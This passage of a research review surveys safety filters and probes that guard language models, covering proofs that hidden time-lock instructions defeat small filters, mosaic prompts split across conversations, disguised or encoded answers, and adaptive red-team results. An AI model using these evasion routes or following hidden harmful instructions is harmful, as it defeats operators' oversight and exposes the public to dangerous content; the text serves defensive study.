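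But the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers counted leaks with the same kind of string matching that the check used, so the check had already blocked almost any reply that would have counted as a leak. A reply that reworded the instructions, or spelled out a credential one character at a time, would have got past both the check and the scoring. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a second check that looks for disguised leaks, though that check could make mistakes. They also advise developers to keep credentials out of the instructions so that the model can't reveal them. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems.

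Nobody can write a similar list for harm. The same sentence about mixing two chemicals can be a safety warning or part of an attack, and harmful answers take too many forms to list. Shire and Kim tried the closest equivalent, a list of suspicious words, and it did badly. A filter for harm has to classify text by its meaning, which is even harder when the guarded model can interpret text that the filter can't.

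## Can a small filter judge text meant for a stronger model?

Filters are usually weaker than the models they guard, because an operator with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead of the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from this argument and proves that, for at least some models, the difference in computing power between filter and model can be enough to defeat every prompt filter.

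### What the theorem says

The theorem is about an operator who doesn't trust a language model and puts a filter in front of it. While training the filter, the operator can send the model prompts and study its answers. The theorem has four main conditions:

- Harmless prompts vary a lot, as they do when millions of people write to a chatbot.
- The filter lets nearly all harmless prompts through. Otherwise it could block everything and never miss an attack.
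- The filter takes far fewer computing steps than the model. If the model takes about $t$ steps per token, the filter must take well under $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model took a trillion steps, this would mean well under a million.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set number of steps to solve, one after another, so using more computers at once doesn't help.

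Under these conditions, there is a model for which an attacker can quickly write harmful prompts that the filter can distinguish from harmless ones little better than by chance. The proof uses ordinary-looking prompts that contain a harmful instruction hidden behind a time-lock puzzle, which only the model has enough time to solve.

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. The theorem relies on a candidate from 1996 that cryptographers still believe is secure, although a large quantum computer would break it.

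The theorem's condition on speed fits encoders well. A twelve-layer encoder judges a prompt in one pass, while a 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs through a million layers in sequence. But the theorem describes what happens as the puzzles get harder and includes no size at which it starts to apply, so nobody can use it to work out whether a particular encoder is too small.

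The theorem also doesn't prove that every model has such prompts, because the model in the proof is specially built. It answers nearly all harmless prompts exactly as an ordinary model would, but it also checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle and follows any harmful instruction it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be "contrived", but argue that theoretical flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, citing a 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. That is a fair reason to take the theorem seriously, but it isn't evidence that any deployed model behaves this way.

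The paper's theorem supports the claim that no method of building fast prompt filters works for every possible model. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Another result covers filters with more computing power than the model, but it assumes the model cooperates with the attacker, for example through a shared secret key.

### When the filter checks the answer

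Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for output filters, which read both the prompt and the answer. For any ordinary model whose answers are sufficiently varied, they construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the ordinary model's answers, even if the filter uses more computation than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the result and also describes the model and the measure of harm as constructed together.

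The proof concerns harm that only a very long calculation would reveal. Ball and colleagues think of the measure of harm as the outside world, where the consequences of an answer eventually show. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain clients be excluded. The result seems most relevant to long plans and complicated code. It has little bearing on an abusive reply, which most people can recognise by reading it.

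### Harmful results from harmless parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, described limits that would remain even if the filter were as capable as the guarded model. A user can request individually harmless pieces of text in separate conversations, then combine them into something harmful. For instance, the parts of a malicious program may all have ordinary uses. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. A filter that judges one conversation at a time never receives the combination, so a larger or better-trained filter would have the same problem.

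But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, someone could get single letters from the model and arrange them into any text, but they would already need to have the harmful text. The danger therefore depends on whether the hard part is making the pieces or combining them, and Glukhov and colleagues say this has to be assessed case by case.

They also prove a stricter result for filters that read only the model's answer. Suppose the model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, and the user can decode it. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a harmful one in code, so a filter that must treat coded and plain versions alike has to either block every answer or allow every answer. The result doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the prompt, where the instructions for the code may appear.

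*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic faced a practical version of this problem when attackers got past its earlier output filter by having the model disguise its answers. Anthropic then switched to a classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. In the Gemma 4 experiments described in an earlier section, more context also helped against harmful tasks split into steps. It wouldn't help if the user spread the steps over several accounts that the operator can't connect. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the whole problem as one of computer security, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

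### Which failures come from the gap in ability?

Most of the failures in earlier sections have more ordinary causes than a filter's small size. For example, telling the harmless security questions in PIDS-Bench from attacks doesn't require a long calculation. Further fine-tuning PIGuard on better data also fixed many misses without a larger network. Small size doesn't explain why a few added tokens can fool a filter either, since they also fooled guards with billions of parameters.

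An operator can test whether a filter's network is too small by training it on examples of a failure and then trying it on new ones. If the misses mostly disappear, the network was large enough. If they don't, the network may be too small, or the training examples may have been too few or too similar.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) gave filters varying amounts of computation and tested them on adversarial prompts with a range of language models. The estimated rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more computation, but it levelled off above zero. A fundamental limit could explain this plateau, but so could blind spots that remain however much computation the filters use.

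The gap in ability between the filter and the model probably matters most when a prompt includes instructions for decoding it. A small filter can learn a code that appears in its training data, but a strong language model can follow instructions for decoding a new one. Disguises like this also worsen the answers the attacker gets, though. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions under two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A more capable model might lose less accuracy.

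### Reading the guarded model's activations

One way to close the gap is to train the filter on the guarded model's activations, which are the vectors its layers produce for each token. A small classifier trained on activations is called a probe. The simplest probe is a single linear layer, like the one at the end of an encoder classifier, but its input comes from a much larger network that has already processed the text.

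A probe avoids the theorem's condition on speed, because the model has done the slow computation by the time the probe runs. In the proof, the model has to solve the puzzle before it can follow the hidden instruction, so its internal state then contains the instruction. The theorem neither rules out nor guarantees that a probe could find it there. Access to the model's weights wouldn't be enough, because a fast filter would still not have time to solve the puzzle.

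Probes also need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

In Anthropic's system, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each conversation. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so one odd token can't trigger an alarm. If the score is high enough, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches the second classifier.

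In an adaptive test of the system, paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious success if it worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table compares the system with three earlier ones that had no probe.

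| System | Serious successes | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly saves a lot of computation, but the improvement in security is much less certain, because even the first system's success rate would have produced only about four serious successes in 198,000 attempts. No attack on the new system worked on all eight questions, but no attack did so on the system in the third row during its paid test either, and experts outside the programme found such attacks on that system using automated tools.

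Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 10,000 make up only 0.5% of the average. One of their new designs takes the highest score instead:

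$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is a vector computed from the activations at token $j$, and $v_1$ to $v_H$ are sets of learned weights that can each pick out a different sign of harm. A suspicious token's score is no longer averaged away, however much harmless text surrounds it.

The best probes classified prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain gave fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of error are wide. Kramár and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, and report that their techniques do not significantly reduce these attacks' success rate. Google has nonetheless deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

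The two adaptive tests are hard to compare because Anthropic tested a probe together with a second classifier and counted only attacks that worked on most of the questions. Google's result is therefore more direct evidence about probes, and it gives little reason to think that access to activations stops an attacker who adapts.

Results on static tests look better. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PIGuard, describes a probe from Alibaba that reads the activations of Qwen3-8B. The probe had an average F1 of 0.827 on harmful requests, compared with 0.814 and 0.834 for two versions of Qwen3Guard, which are separate guards built from the same model. But adding harmless text to a prompt can weaken a probe. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, trained a probe that reads only the last token of the prompt. Its F1 fell from 0.863 to 0.815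 when they added 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts.

### Does sharing a model mean sharing its mistakes?

A probe might inherit the guarded model's mistakes. If a fictional story leads the model to process a harmful request as harmless, the probe receives activations that reflect the same error. *PGuard* suggests that role-play and fiction attacks may leave too little trace in the activations. The probe could then fail on the same texts as the model and add little protection.

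*Before the Last Token* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model could then agree to a request that its activations represent as harmful, and a probe of those activations could catch the mistake. But the paper found that probes using only the final token's activations missed some harmful requests wrapped in other text, and using more of the information in those activations did not reliably help.

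Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores matched the Haiku-based classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. This may explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well. However, the comparison is only between filters, so it does not show whether the probe fails on the same texts as the model it guards.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) comes closer to the question. It tested several defences around one model and found that they tended to fail on the same requests. Differences in how hard each harmful behaviour was to elicit from the undefended model accounted for 71% of this association, and repeat runs of the same attack varied enough to account for the rest. The researchers had expected the shared model to be the cause, but the experiment could neither confirm nor rule this out because every defence guarded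 the same model. Testing it would require putting the same defences around different models.

Many operators can't use a probe because they reach the guarded model through an online service that doesn't expose its activations. Probes are also tied to one model, and PGuard needs retraining even when the replacement comes from the same family. A separate encoder gives the same verdicts whichever model it guards, but AutoDojo showed that the protection those verdicts provide can vary greatly from model to model.
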